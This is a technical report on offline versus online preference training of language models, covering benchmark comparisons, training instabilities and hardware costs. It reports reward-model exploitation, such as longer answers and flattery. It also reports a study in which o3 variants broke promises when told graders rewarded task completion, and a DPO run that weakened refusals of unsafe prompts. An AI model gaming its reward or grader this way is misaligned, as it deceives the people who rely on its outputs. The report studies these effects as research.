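Another reason for doubt is that the data loader ignored the random seed, so supposedly independent offline runs were usually identical. When Li fixed this fault and repeated the runs at 1.5 billion parameters, DPO's average fell from 51.2% to 49.1% and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%. The results at 7 billion parameters predate the fix, so SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at that size effectively rests on one run of each.

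The comparison of 20 DPO variants used 1.5-billion-parameter models and five runs per variant. ORPO had the best average, 53.9% against 49.8% for ordinary DPO, but the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Only SimPO differed significantly from ordinary DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. These results are a good reason to start with ordinary DPO. They don't prove that the variants are equally good, because with five runs each, even a four-point improvement was not significant.

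The results on other tests may matter more to the shop than these rankings. The 8.9-point gap between online GRPO and DPO on GSM8K shrank to less than 0.1 points on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. On three tests of general knowledge and common sense, no method changed the 1.5-billion model's average by more than 0.3 points. Choosing a better training method helped almost exclusively with the kind of problem in the training data.

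### Fine-tuning on the model's correct answers

Part of GRPO's advantage might come simply from training on good answers that the model itself generated. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can test this. The model generates several answers to each prompt, a scorer discards the poor ones, and ordinary SFT trains the model on the rest. The shop could do this with its existing code.

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared this method with GRPO on one family of synthetic tasks, using LoRA and three runs per configuration. GRPO scored 10.9 points higher on a curated set of prompts. With equal numbers of rollouts, it scored 8.4 points higher on easy prompts and 9.2 points higher on mixed ones. Better prompt selection did not help the simpler method, which scored 2.7 points lower on the curated prompts than on the full mixed set.

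Repeating the sampling with the updated model for three rounds recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30% of the gap. Semi-online DPO recovered nearly all of the gap in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, but their chat runs with s = 10 had 150 rounds, and DPO also learns from the rejected answers. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards those answers, so nothing in its loss makes a wrong answer less likely.

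### Two cases in favour of offline training

The Danish comparison in CROCO is the clearest case of offline DPO doing better. The offline run gained an average of about 0.6 points across seven tests, and Zhang and colleagues found that it reached this level by step 200 and held it.

The Danish tests cover areas such as reading comprehension, idioms and the Danish citizenship exam. Preference training on general instructions is unlikely to improve a model's knowledge of idioms, which may be why even the offline gain was so small. Offline DPO had a clearer effect on open-ended prompts, giving EuroLLM win rates of 53.8% to 58.4% against the starting model across seven languages, with Qwen3.6 as the judge. The comparison between offline and online training used only the Danish tests, so it did not include the kind of task on which online DPO did so well elsewhere.

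Zhang and colleagues blame a feedback loop in which the online policy learns to exploit the reward model's biases, whereas offline training uses the reward model only once, to label a fixed set of answers. This is plausible, but they give no reward measurements to confirm it. Lanchantin and colleagues also used a separate reward model, yet their online runs improved greatly on benchmarks scored by a different judge. The Danish online run had fewer answers per prompt, which could also have hurt it by reducing the contrast between the best and worst answers.

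In the same experiments, EuroLLM did worse in five of seven languages when it trained offline on answers from aya-3B, a smaller model, than when it trained on its own answers. The exceptions were Danish and Italian. Because aya-3B is also a weaker model, the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the answers' origin from that of their quality.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue for offline training in *OffSeeker*, which tests it on a much harder task. They built a research agent that answers questions by repeatedly searching the web and reading pages. They first fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 33,000 records of successful searches. The resulting model then attempted each new question several times, and a language model graded the attempts. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave up to four preference pairs per question. DPO on about 21,000 of these pairs raised the score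 on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points.

The finished agent beat some larger agents trained online. On BrowseComp-ZH, a test of difficult searches in Chinese, it scored 26.6 against 25.5 for WebSailor-32B. But WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained online, did better on three of the six benchmarks, including this one, where it scored 31.8. The agents had different training data, so we can't isolate the effect of online training by comparing their scores.

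The scores of two other agents before and after online training are more informative. On BrowseComp-ZH, DeepDive-9B fell from 15.7 to 15.1, while a 30-billion-parameter version of WebSailor rose from 28.3 to 44.1. Offline DPO added 2.4 points to OffSeeker on the same test. The WebSailor result suggests that a small team may give up a large improvement by skipping online training, although Zhou and colleagues are right that such a team can build a capable agent without it.

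Their main argument for offline training is its lower cost. In a trial of GRPO, 50 updates used about $350 of web searches, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes. They list the search cost of their offline training as zero, which leaves out the searches needed to create the dataset. At the reported 11 tool calls per question, the dataset's 33,000 records represent roughly 370,000 calls. If all of those had been searches, they would have cost about $370 at the same price, but a team pays for the offline dataset only once and can reuse it in every later run.

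### What accounts for the disagreement

The benchmarks differ too much to compare their point gaps directly, but looking at the gaps alongside the training data helps to explain the pattern. In the table, "the model itself" means the starting model or an earlier version of the policy.

| Comparison | Training task | Test | Author of the offline answers | Online lead over offline DPO, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
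| Xu and colleagues, PPO | Competitive programming | CodeContest | Programs from the dataset | 22.4 |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO | Maths problems | Math500 | The model itself | 5.0 |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO | User requests | AlpacaEval 2.0 | The model itself | 23.4 |
| Li, GRPO | School maths | GSM8K | The model itself | 8.9 |
| Li, GRPO | School maths | MATH | The model itself | 0.1 |
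| Zhang and colleagues, online DPO | Translated instructions | Danish language and knowledge | The model itself | About −0.6 |

The match between training and testing seems to matter most. Online training had a clear lead in every row where the test resembled the training task, and almost none in the others. Li's two rows are the best evidence because they compare the same trained models. A shop that trains its assistant on real customer questions and judges it on similar ones has this match, which favoured online training in these comparisons.

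The source of the offline answers explains DPO's worst failures. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, DPO performed badly when the preference pairs came from a source other than the model being trained. Fine-tuning on the dataset's answers or generating new ones improved safety considerably. Lanchantin and colleagues used the model's own answers in their offline runs and still found a gap of more than 23 points between offline and online training on AlpacaEval. Answers from the starting model can teach the policy to avoid its original mistakes, but they contain few examples of the mistakes it makes after it has improved.

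Reward quality probably matters too, although none of these comparisons changed only the reward model. Unlike a program that checks maths answers, a reward model may become less reliable during training, and it can help the policy only if it agrees with whoever judges the final answers. Athene-RM-8B apparently agreed well with GPT-4o about chat. The experiments with deliberately flipped labels provide more direct evidence, because iterative DPO fell below offline DPO once enough labels were wrong. Before training online, the shop should have its supervisors judge a few hundred pairs of the model's own replies and check how often the reward model agrees with them.

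Li's reversal concerns only offline methods, so model size explains less than the reversal suggests. In Xu and colleagues' programming experiments, PPO did slightly worse than SFT with 7 billion parameters, but 2.7 points better with 13 billion and 5.8 points better with 34 billion. Li also found that GRPO overtook the offline methods as the model grew, and suggests that the larger model wrote enough correct solutions to learn from. Online training has nothing to reinforce if every rollout is wrong. The shop should have less trouble with this than a team working on competitive programming, because a current eight-billion-parameter model will already write short, correct replies to some customers' questions.

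## Training logs and the ways runs become unstable

An offline run has fewer parts that can break than an online run, and its curves are usually smoother. But it can make a model worse while the loss falls as expected, so offline training's reputation for stability is only partly deserved. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reflects that reputation. It describes the spread of DPO as a shift to "stable offline optimization" and calls PPO notoriously sensitive to its settings.

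### Chosen answers that become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so the +2 and −3 of the earlier parcel example (with β = 0.1) give the same loss as −2 and −7:

| Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Gap | Loss | Chosen reply's probability, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −3 | 5 | 0.474 | 7.4 times |
| −2 | −7 | 5 | 0.474 | 0.14 times |

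In the second row, both replies have become less likely, so the policy must be generating other replies more often. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good replies, such as the same advice in other words, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

"Unintentional Unalignment" (Razin et al., 2024) reports that preference training can shift probability from the preferred answer to one with the opposite meaning, which it calls catastrophic likelihood displacement, even with a single prompt and one-word answers. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply.

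The cause is overlap between the two answers. Pushing the rejected answer down also pushes down whatever the chosen answer shares with it. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. Chen and colleagues show that under DPO the chosen answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

|g_c|² − g_c · g_r

The first term makes the chosen answer more likely and the second makes it less likely. Suppose g_c has length 1, g_r has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. The change for the chosen answer is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so it becomes less likely. The change for the rejected answer is 1.2 − 4 = −2.8, so the gap still widens and the loss still falls.

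A long rejected answer tends to make this worse, and the furniture shop's pairs have short chosen replies and long rejected ones. Razin and colleagues noticed the same difference in length in the pairs that caused the most displacement. They sum the network's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen answer to get H_c, do the same for the rejected answer to get H_r, and score the pair as H_c · H_r − |H_c|². This centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score has the same form as the expression above with its sign reversed. When they trained models on groups of 512 pairs, the chosen answers' probability fell further in groups with higher scores.

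DPO can make a model refuse fewer unsafe prompts even when it is trained on its own answers, which many teams assume are safe to train on. In one experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered each unsafe prompt twice, and refusals were labelled as better than compliance. For over 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals. Running DPO on such similar pairs cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the data were meant only to teach refusal.

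A falling log-probability for the chosen answers is the sign of instability in the logs. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows a typical curve, in which the log-probability of the chosen answer rises slowly and then declines, while that of the rejected answer falls throughout. Plots of only the loss or the margin don't show this decline.

A falling curve doesn't always mean harm. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) tracked the probability that speech models assigned to expert recordings during training. In some runs it fell while the generated speech became easier to understand, and in others it rose while the speech got worse. A fall is therefore a reason for the shop to read some fresh replies before it stops the run.

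The best-supported remedy is to remove pairs whose answers are too alike. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in refusals, as did keeping up to 15%. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. Chen and colleagues rebalance the chosen and rejected parts of the gradient during training, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for losses that resist the problem. The shop could start more simply by dropping pairs whose replies its supervisors can hardly tell apart.

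Training on newly sampled answers may reduce the need for these measures. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the probabilities of chosen answers fell little during online and semi-online DPO on maths, and they think this is why adding an SFT term made no difference there.

### Overfitting and random seeds

Training on a fixed dataset can also repeat the same examples many times. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments, 1,500 updates of 32 pairs each amounted to about 48 passes over 1,000 prompts. After that many passes, a model trained offline can memorise individual judgements, including mistaken ones. The usual sign is that the loss keeps falling on the training pairs but starts to rise on held-out pairs. In case the model got worse late in training, Lanchantin and colleagues saved checkpoints and chose the one with the best reward on held-out prompts. Other remedies are fewer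 passes, more varied prompts and the IPO loss.

The random seed also affects results, because it sets the order of the pairs and the starting values of a LoRA adapter. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two KTO runs with the same data and starting model scored 35.0% and 41.5% on questions about four events. Their overall scores were closer, at 47.8% and 50.3%, and two SimPO runs both scored 57.2%.

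Other measurements of the variation between seeds vary widely. Li found a standard deviation of 2.27 points for ordinary DPO over five seeds, while *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found only 0.3 to 0.5 points over three. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), the gain from DPO was much larger than its variation over five seeds. A team can't know in advance how much its own results will vary, so it should repeat its main run with about three seeds before believing a two-point improvement.

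A model can perform well even when its training loss diverges. In Li's comparison, the loss for SPPO, a DPO variant, diverged to 84, yet its models averaged 52.6% on school maths, compared with 49.8% for ordinary DPO.

### Sudden divergence and PPO's many settings

Lanchantin and colleagues report frequent instabilities in DPO training, in which a run that had been learning suddenly diverged. Their remedy was a setting in Adam, the usual optimiser, which changes each weight by

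learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. The small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, is mainly to prevent division by zero.

With ε = 10⁻⁸, a weight with a steady, near-zero gradient of 10⁻⁶ moves 99% as far as it would with a large gradient. With ε = 10⁻⁴, it moves only about 1% as far. A weight with a gradient of 10⁻² moves at least 99% as far in both cases. The larger ε therefore suppresses movement only where the gradient carries little information, and Lanchantin and colleagues suggest this is why it helped.

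They set ε to 10⁻⁴ for maths and kept it at 10⁻⁸ for chat, with a gradient limit one tenth as large. A larger ε slows learning, but a higher learning rate can make up for it. Semi-online DPO with s = 100 worked on maths but was too unstable on chat, where 100 updates meant three passes over the prompts without new answers. Settings that work on one task may not work on another.

A low β can also ruin an offline run. When Vu and colleagues lowered it from 0.1 to 0.01 in DPO on a speech model, the word error rate rose from 4.59% to 29.78%, compared with 3.87% for the starting model. At β = 0.01, the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios must reach about 220 before the model predicts the preference with 90% confidence, so there is little to stop training from widening it. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same β for chat without such damage, so a value this low isn't always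 harmful.

PPO has more settings to get wrong, and in Xu and colleagues' programming runs, better settings more than doubled the score. Its critic can also fail to learn.

Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *BiasGRPO*, trained Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, to write less biased text. Under PPO, the reward curve was jagged and the critic's loss fell only from 0.251 to 0.213, which suggests that the critic learned little. The reward's standard deviation averaged 0.143 under PPO and 0.067 under GRPO. The lower deviation under GRPO supports dropping a critic that isn't learning, but it can also mean that the answers have become alike. All the methods used the same learning rate, so PPO might have done better with a different one.

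### Answers that shrink, converge or grow

In Lanchantin and colleagues' maths experiments, some online DPO runs collapsed into very short answers, and the reward on held-out problems fell as the answers got shorter. This happened when they kept the original reference model throughout instead of replacing it whenever they updated the generator. Faster training also raised the risk of collapse.

Early in training, the model's shorter answers were more often correct than its longer ones, so the policy could at first raise its reward by writing less. In some runs, the answers became too short to contain enough working. With a refreshed reference model, the answers gradually grew longer instead, which is a little surprising because refreshing the reference lets the policy drift further overall. The chat runs used a fixed reference and didn't collapse in this way.

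The furniture shop has a particular reason to watch for this failure because it wants shorter replies and could mistake a collapse for success. It should plot reply length alongside the share of replies that state the correct refund deadline. If both fall, the model is leaving out information the customer needs.

Entropy can collapse while response length stays steady. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39, while a split of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% has an entropy of 0.17. As entropy falls, the rollouts for a prompt become nearly identical and their scores tie, which leaves GRPO and online DPO with no score differences to train on.

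Lanchantin and colleagues saw a large fall in entropy on maths with every method except offline DPO, and a smaller one on chat. Entropy may have collapsed in the offline runs too without showing up, because they measured it on the training answers, which in those runs came from the old model rather than the current one. They tried rewarding higher entropy directly, at several strengths, but couldn't keep entropy reliably stable. The maths runs where entropy fell still beat offline training by a clear margin, so a fall in entropy alone is no reason to stop a run. It becomes a problem when the share of tied groups climbs and held-out accuracy stops improving.

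On chat tasks, answers grew longer because the reward model, Athene-RM-8B, tended to score long answers higher, and the online and semi-online policies learned to exploit this. A team can retrain the reward model to reduce the bias, subtract a length penalty from the reward, or choose the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted reward. Lanchantin and colleagues chose the last option because it was the simplest. For the shop, long answers are the original complaint, so it should put the penalty into the reward rather than rely on checkpoint selection alone.

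### Stale rollouts

Many online systems keep generating answers while the learner updates the policy. This saves time, but the learner then trains on answers from an older policy. An importance weight corrects for this. For a whole answer, it is the product of the tokens' probability ratios, the same ratios that PPO uses.

An answer's weight is the product of its per-token probability ratios, so small differences compound. If the current policy gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability 2% higher than before, the weight is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. If each probability is 2% lower, the weight is about 0.018. Most answers in a batch then have weights near zero, and a few have very large ones. Researchers call such weights heavy-tailed. The tail gets heavier as the answers get longer and the generator gets older.

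The effective sample size measures how many answers really contribute to an update:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Eight equally weighted answers have an effective sample size of 8. If seven have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 20, the effective sample size is 1.4, and the policy learns mostly from that one answer.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on maths using answers generated up to ten updates earlier. The effective sample size fell first, then the KL divergence between the generator and the learner rose sharply and the reward dropped abruptly. Capping each importance weight at 8 delayed the collapse longer than the other caps they tried, but didn't prevent it.

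Their method, variance controlled policy optimisation (VCPO), keeps that limit and adds two controls. It multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the effective sample size relative to its normal value. In the example with eight answers, this would cut the learning rate to about 41%. It also replaces the ordinary average reward with the baseline

b = Σ w²|g|²R / Σ w²|g|²

where w is an answer's weight, g its gradient and R its reward. The answers that could disturb the update most therefore have the most influence on the baseline, which reduces the noise.

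With VCPO, training stayed stable on answers up to 128 updates old and matched training on fully fresh answers. In a separate experiment on a long task that involved calling tools, it reached the same accuracy in about 42 hours instead of 105, using answers at most two updates old. Huang and colleagues also found that the time savings had levelled off by a lag of ten updates. The tests covered models of up to seven billion parameters, which includes the size the shop is likely to use.

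Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, found that larger lags slowed early learning in Qwen3 8B, most clearly at eight updates. Some of the lag arose while the model wrote an answer and some while the finished answer waited in a queue. Their system discards surplus answers when the queue grows too long. It considers how far the policy has moved on the text already written as well as each answer's age, because long answers to hard questions take more time to write.

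Limiting weights one by one distorts the average update. In *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, He, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead limit the average weight of a group. If four weights are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 4.5, their average is 1.5. With a limit of 1.2, the method multiplies all four by 0.8, which leaves the direction of that group's update unchanged. It did best among the stable methods in their tests with long delays.

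A small team can avoid most of this by waiting for each batch to finish, or by allowing a lag of one or two updates. Semi-online DPO has no importance weights that could grow too large, but its problems on chat at s = 100 show that old answers can still do harm.

### Two engines, two probabilities

Even fresh rollouts can differ slightly from what the model being trained would produce, because most systems generate text with one program, built for speed, and train with another. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that the two programs can give the same token different probabilities even when their weights are identical. The programs may round numbers differently or do the same calculation in a different order.

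If the generation engine gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the training engine gives it 0.49, the probability ratio is 0.98 before the policy has changed. Such errors partly cancel over a long answer, but not always, and PPO or GRPO may treat the remaining error as a real change in the policy.

To check for a mismatch, the team should have the generation and training engines score the same tokens before the first update on a fresh batch and plot the difference, which ought to be close to zero. If it grows during training, storing numbers in the 16-bit format FP16 instead of BF16 can help, because FP16 keeps more digits. Limiting the importance weights also helps. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, the two engines may also choose different parts. Recording the generator's choices and replaying them in training fixes this. Huang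 and colleagues found that FP16 delayed collapse on stale rollouts without preventing it, so a team shouldn't expect FP16 to fix both the engine mismatch and the problems caused by stale rollouts.

DPO is less exposed to mismatches between the generator's probabilities and the training engine's. Even in its online form, it can take only the text from the generator and compute every probability it needs in the training engine.

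### Over-optimisation in the logs

In online over-optimisation, the reward model's score climbs steadily while an independent judge's ratings level off or fall. The first symptom is often longer responses, but it could also be flattery, stock phrases or needless apologies.

An offline run has no such score to plot. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes how DPO's loss can keep improving while the generated answers stop improving or become worse than the starting model's. Tang and colleagues showed that both online and offline training can over-optimise, with curves that rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. For offline training, the 2026 paper proposes training several LoRA adapters on separate parts of the dataset and combining them cautiously, so that a quirk of one part has less influence. Stopping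 earlier or raising β is simpler and can be tried first.

A policy can also learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training and trained them on documents about what the grader rewards. Later versions were generally more likely to do what the documents described as rewarded. One late version broke a promise in 87% of trials when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty.

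### How stable offline training really is

An ordinary offline run has no critic, no queue of stale rollouts and no second engine, so several kinds of failure can't happen. In Reddy and colleagues' experiment, the offline curve rose smoothly and then levelled off early. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared five sequences of training stages over three seeds and found that DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed.

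But offline logs are smooth partly because they are computed on a fixed set of answers, so they don't show what the model now writes. Offline training failed seriously in the refusal experiment, the speech model and the DPO model that solved no CodeContest problems, and Lanchantin and colleagues also saw DPO runs diverge suddenly. Offline runs are less likely to crash but more likely to fail unnoticed. They also take little compute to repeat, which may be their most useful kind of stability for a small team.

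What a team should plot depends on the method:

| Training | What to monitor | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers, separately | Both fall steadily |
| Offline | Loss on held-out pairs | It rises while the training loss falls |
| Offline | New replies to a fixed set of prompts, at every checkpoint | They get worse, or change sharply in length |
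| Online | Reward, next to an independent judge's win rate | Reward rises and the win rate doesn't |
| Online | Answer length, entropy and the share of tied groups | A sudden change, or ties in most groups |
| Online | KL divergence and gradient size | A spike |
| PPO | The critic's loss | It hardly falls |
| Online with a lag | Age of the rollouts and effective sample size | A few answers dominate the batch |
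| PPO or GRPO with two engines | Difference in log-probability on fresh rollouts | It grows during training |

The third row takes the most discipline because offline training software doesn't need to generate text, so a team has to add that step itself. The shop could pick 50 real questions, including the one about the missing parcel, and have a supervisor read each checkpoint's replies.

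## Measured demands on memory, GPU time and serving software

In an offline run, the furniture shop needs serving software only at checkpoints, to generate the 50 new replies that a supervisor reads each time. An online run generates hundreds or thousands of replies before each update, so the software has to keep working throughout training.

"Serving" a model can mean generating answers during training or answering customers afterwards. The same engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, can do both, but Gholipour and colleagues list several differences between the two jobs. Customers' questions arrive unpredictably, and every customer wants a quick reply. During training, the team knows the whole batch of prompts in advance and can process them in any order, because only the batch's finishing time matters. The model that customers use also stays the same for long periods, whereas the policy in an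 online run keeps changing. Choosing between offline and online training greatly affects the resources needed for generation during training, but has very little effect on those needed to answer customers.

### Memory for an eight-billion-parameter model

Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *HybridFlow* that the reference and reward models need only their weights in GPU memory, while the policy and the critic also need gradients and optimiser state. In a common set-up, each trained parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a higher-precision copy of the weight, and 8 for the two running averages that Adam keeps. A frozen parameter takes 2 bytes. A model with eight billion parameters therefore takes 128 GB if all of it is trained and 16 GB if it is frozen.

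The table adds up these figures, assuming every model in the run has eight billion parameters. It leaves out activations, the intermediate results that training stores while processing text. These grow with the number and length of the answers in each batch. The generator also needs a cache, whose size depends on the answers.

| Run | Models in memory | Full training | With LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
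| DPO | Policy, reference | 144 GB | 17 GB |
| DPO with saved reference probabilities | Policy | 128 GB | 17 GB |
| GRPO with a program as scorer and no KL penalty | Policy, generator | 144 GB plus cache | 33 GB plus cache |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy, reference, reward model, generator | 176 GB plus cache | 49 GB plus cache |
| PPO with a reward model | Policy, reference, reward model, generator, critic | 304 GB plus cache | 65 GB plus cache |

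Full training would need at least two 80 GB GPUs for DPO, three for GRPO with a reward model and four for PPO. Activations and the cache usually raise these numbers. PPO needs more memory than GRPO only because of its critic. If a program scores the answers and the team drops the KL penalty, GRPO needs no more memory for its models than offline DPO.

The reward model can also be much larger than the policy. Sheng and colleagues mention 7-billion-parameter policies paired with 70-billion-parameter reward models and critics. A frozen reward model of that size takes 140 GB of memory, nearly as much as an entire DPO run on an 8-billion-parameter model.

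Online DPO with a reward model needs the same models as GRPO. But Lanchantin and colleagues note that DPO needs less memory for activations, because each update processes only two answers per prompt, while GRPO processes the whole group. A GRPO trainer can process the group in smaller pieces, but this takes more time.

Iterative DPO is easier to fit on a small machine because the shop could load the generator, the reward model and the trainer one at a time. The largest stage needs 144 GB of memory, the same as offline DPO.

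### Savings from LoRA and saved reference probabilities

A rank-16 LoRA adapter on all the large matrices in Llama 3.1 8B has about 42 million parameters, which take 0.7 GB at 16 bytes each. The frozen base model takes another 16 GB and can also act as the reference model. The DPO trainer in the TRL training library uses it this way automatically, according to Mintlify's guide *PEFT integration*. The total for DPO falls from 144 GB to about 17 GB, which fits easily on one 80 GB GPU.

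The base model is the right reference only if its weights already include the SFT updates. The training library described in AgileRL's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* avoids this requirement by default by keeping a second, frozen adapter as the reference. A frozen adapter of this size takes only 84 MB.

In full-model training, saving the reference model's probabilities beforehand frees 16 GB of memory. With LoRA, this frees no memory because the base model has to stay loaded anyway, but training still skips the reference model's calculations.

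According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, TRL's manual page for the method, a team can't save the reference model's probabilities in advance if it streams its dataset or refreshes the reference model during training. It also can't use saved probabilities with the Liger Kernel, an add-on that Hugging Face says cuts memory use by 60%. In an online run, the answers don't exist before training starts, so the reference model has to score each new batch.

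According to the same page, the DPO trainer loads weights in 32-bit precision by default if the user gives it only a model's name. A separate reference model loaded this way would take 32 GB instead of 16 GB, which could be more memory than the shop planned for.

### The generator's cache

To choose the next token, a language model uses lists of numbers, known as keys and values, that it has already computed for every earlier token. The generation engine stores them in a KV cache to avoid computing them again. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, with 128 numbers in each. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes

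2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB

where the first 2 counts keys and values.

A 100-token question with a 200-token reply takes up about 38 MiB of the cache. Generating eight replies to each of 64 questions at once, 512 replies in total, can bring the cache to 20 GB, slightly more than the generator's weights. A 16,000-token answer from a reasoning model needs about 2 GB, so 512 of them would need more than 1,000 GB. The engine then has to process them in smaller groups, which takes longer.

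LoRA doesn't shrink the key-value cache much, because the base model still processes every token. An online LoRA run can therefore use more memory for the cache than for everything it trains.

### The parts of an online system

An online system has a generation engine, a scorer, a trainer and a way to send new weights from the trainer to the engine. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs for training and 8 for inference in most of their experiments. They used 16 for inference in the runs that mixed maths and chat.

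Their trainer ran as an ordinary training program. The generator, reference model and reward model ran as separate processes under Ray, a tool for coordinating programs across many machines. This separation let them add reward models without taking memory from the trainer. After each update, the new weights went directly from the training GPUs to the generator.

The 40 H200 GPUs in this layout had 141 GB of memory each, or about 5,600 GB in total, roughly 32 times the 176 GB minimum in the table. Most of that hardware was there to make the experiments faster. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same allocation for offline DPO, so their setup doesn't show how many GPUs the shop would save by training offline.

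A smaller team can put the generator and the trainer on the same GPUs. According to Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a comparison of 16 open-source libraries for online training, this setup needs fewer GPUs and barely has to move the weights, but generation and training have to take turns. With separate GPUs, one group can generate the next batch while the other trains on the current one, but each group sits idle whenever it has to wait for the other.

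Sharing can also reduce peak GPU memory use. While the generator runs, the software can move the optimiser state to the computer's main memory and use the freed GPU memory for the cache. It has to move the state back before the next update, which takes time.

When training and generation run on separate GPUs, each transfer of an eight-billion-parameter model's weights moves 16 GB. Hugging Face says this typically takes 100 to 500 milliseconds with the most common transfer method, which is negligible next to a generation phase of many seconds. Transfers can take a larger share of the time with larger models. Sheng and colleagues cite an earlier system in which moving the 140 GB of a 70-billion-parameter policy took up to 36.4% of each iteration. With LoRA, the trainer can send only the 84 MB adapter, which Hugging Face says can take less than a millisecond. However, few of the 16 libraries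 supported LoRA well in March 2026, so the shop should check for LoRA support before choosing a library.

Offline DPO needs only the trainer. Iterative DPO also needs a generator and a scorer, but the three components can exchange text files, and the team can restart any stage that fails. A managed training service can run all the parts of an online system for a team that doesn't want to run them itself.

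### How much of a step generation takes

The share of time spent generating answers depends mainly on their length. Gholipour and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on 16 Huawei Ascend processors and timed the first 60 steps. They matched prompt and answer lengths to a week of real requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Generation took 49% of the average step, and 58% when they lengthened the answers to imitate extended reasoning.

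These figures are probably the most useful for the shop, because the lengths came from ordinary production traffic. However, the model was four times the size of the shop's and ran on different hardware.

Other measurements are higher. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that generation took more than 68.4% of the time in RLHF. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 70% with answers limited to 16,000 tokens. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 84% on programming and 91% on maths for 32-billion-parameter models trained with the same limit. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, generation took over 95% of the time.

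The limit alone doesn't determine the result, since figures of 70% and 91% were both reported under the same limit. The result also depends on how many answers come close to the limit, the size of the model, and how the team divides its GPUs. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 50% to 80%. Sheng and colleagues' figure of 58.9% isn't directly comparable because it covers both generation and the policy's training.

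The share of a training step spent on generation limits how much training gains from faster generation. If generation takes 49% of a step and the shop doubles its speed, the step takes 51% + 24.5% = 75.5% as long, so training runs about 1.3 times as fast. At 91%, the same doubling makes training about 1.8 times as fast. Teams that train reasoning models therefore have much more reason than the shop to invest in complicated generation software.

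Actual times show the same difference. In a benchmark that Hugging Face cites, a model with seven billion parameters generated about 6,300 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100, in total across the answers it was writing at once. The table gives Hugging Face's estimates for 512 answers on one GPU. The first row is an added estimate for the shop's short replies, calculated the same way.

| Length of each answer | Total tokens | Time with 7 billion parameters | Time with 32 billion parameters |
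|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | About 0.1 million | 16 seconds | 85 seconds |
| 2,000 tokens | About 1 million | 3 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 8,000 tokens | About 4 million | 11 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 32,000 tokens | About 16 million | 45 minutes | 3.7 hours |

At 16 seconds per update, 500 updates would need a little over two hours of generation, which is feasible for the shop. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the GPU stays busy until the last answer is finished.

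Offline training avoids the time spent on generation, which helps to explain why DP3O finished 42% sooner than iterative DPO. But removing a phase that takes half of each step only halves the step time, so generation alone is unlikely to explain the 46-fold gap in training time in Li's smallest runs.

### Why a few long answers leave GPUs idle

To produce one token, a GPU has to read all of the model's weights from its memory. An eight-billion-parameter model has 16 GB of weights. If the GPU is generating 100 answers at once, it can read the weights once and produce the next token for all of them. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) measured this in *PipelineRL*, using a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on an H100. The total number of tokens per second rose almost in proportion to the number of answers generated at once, up to 128 answers.

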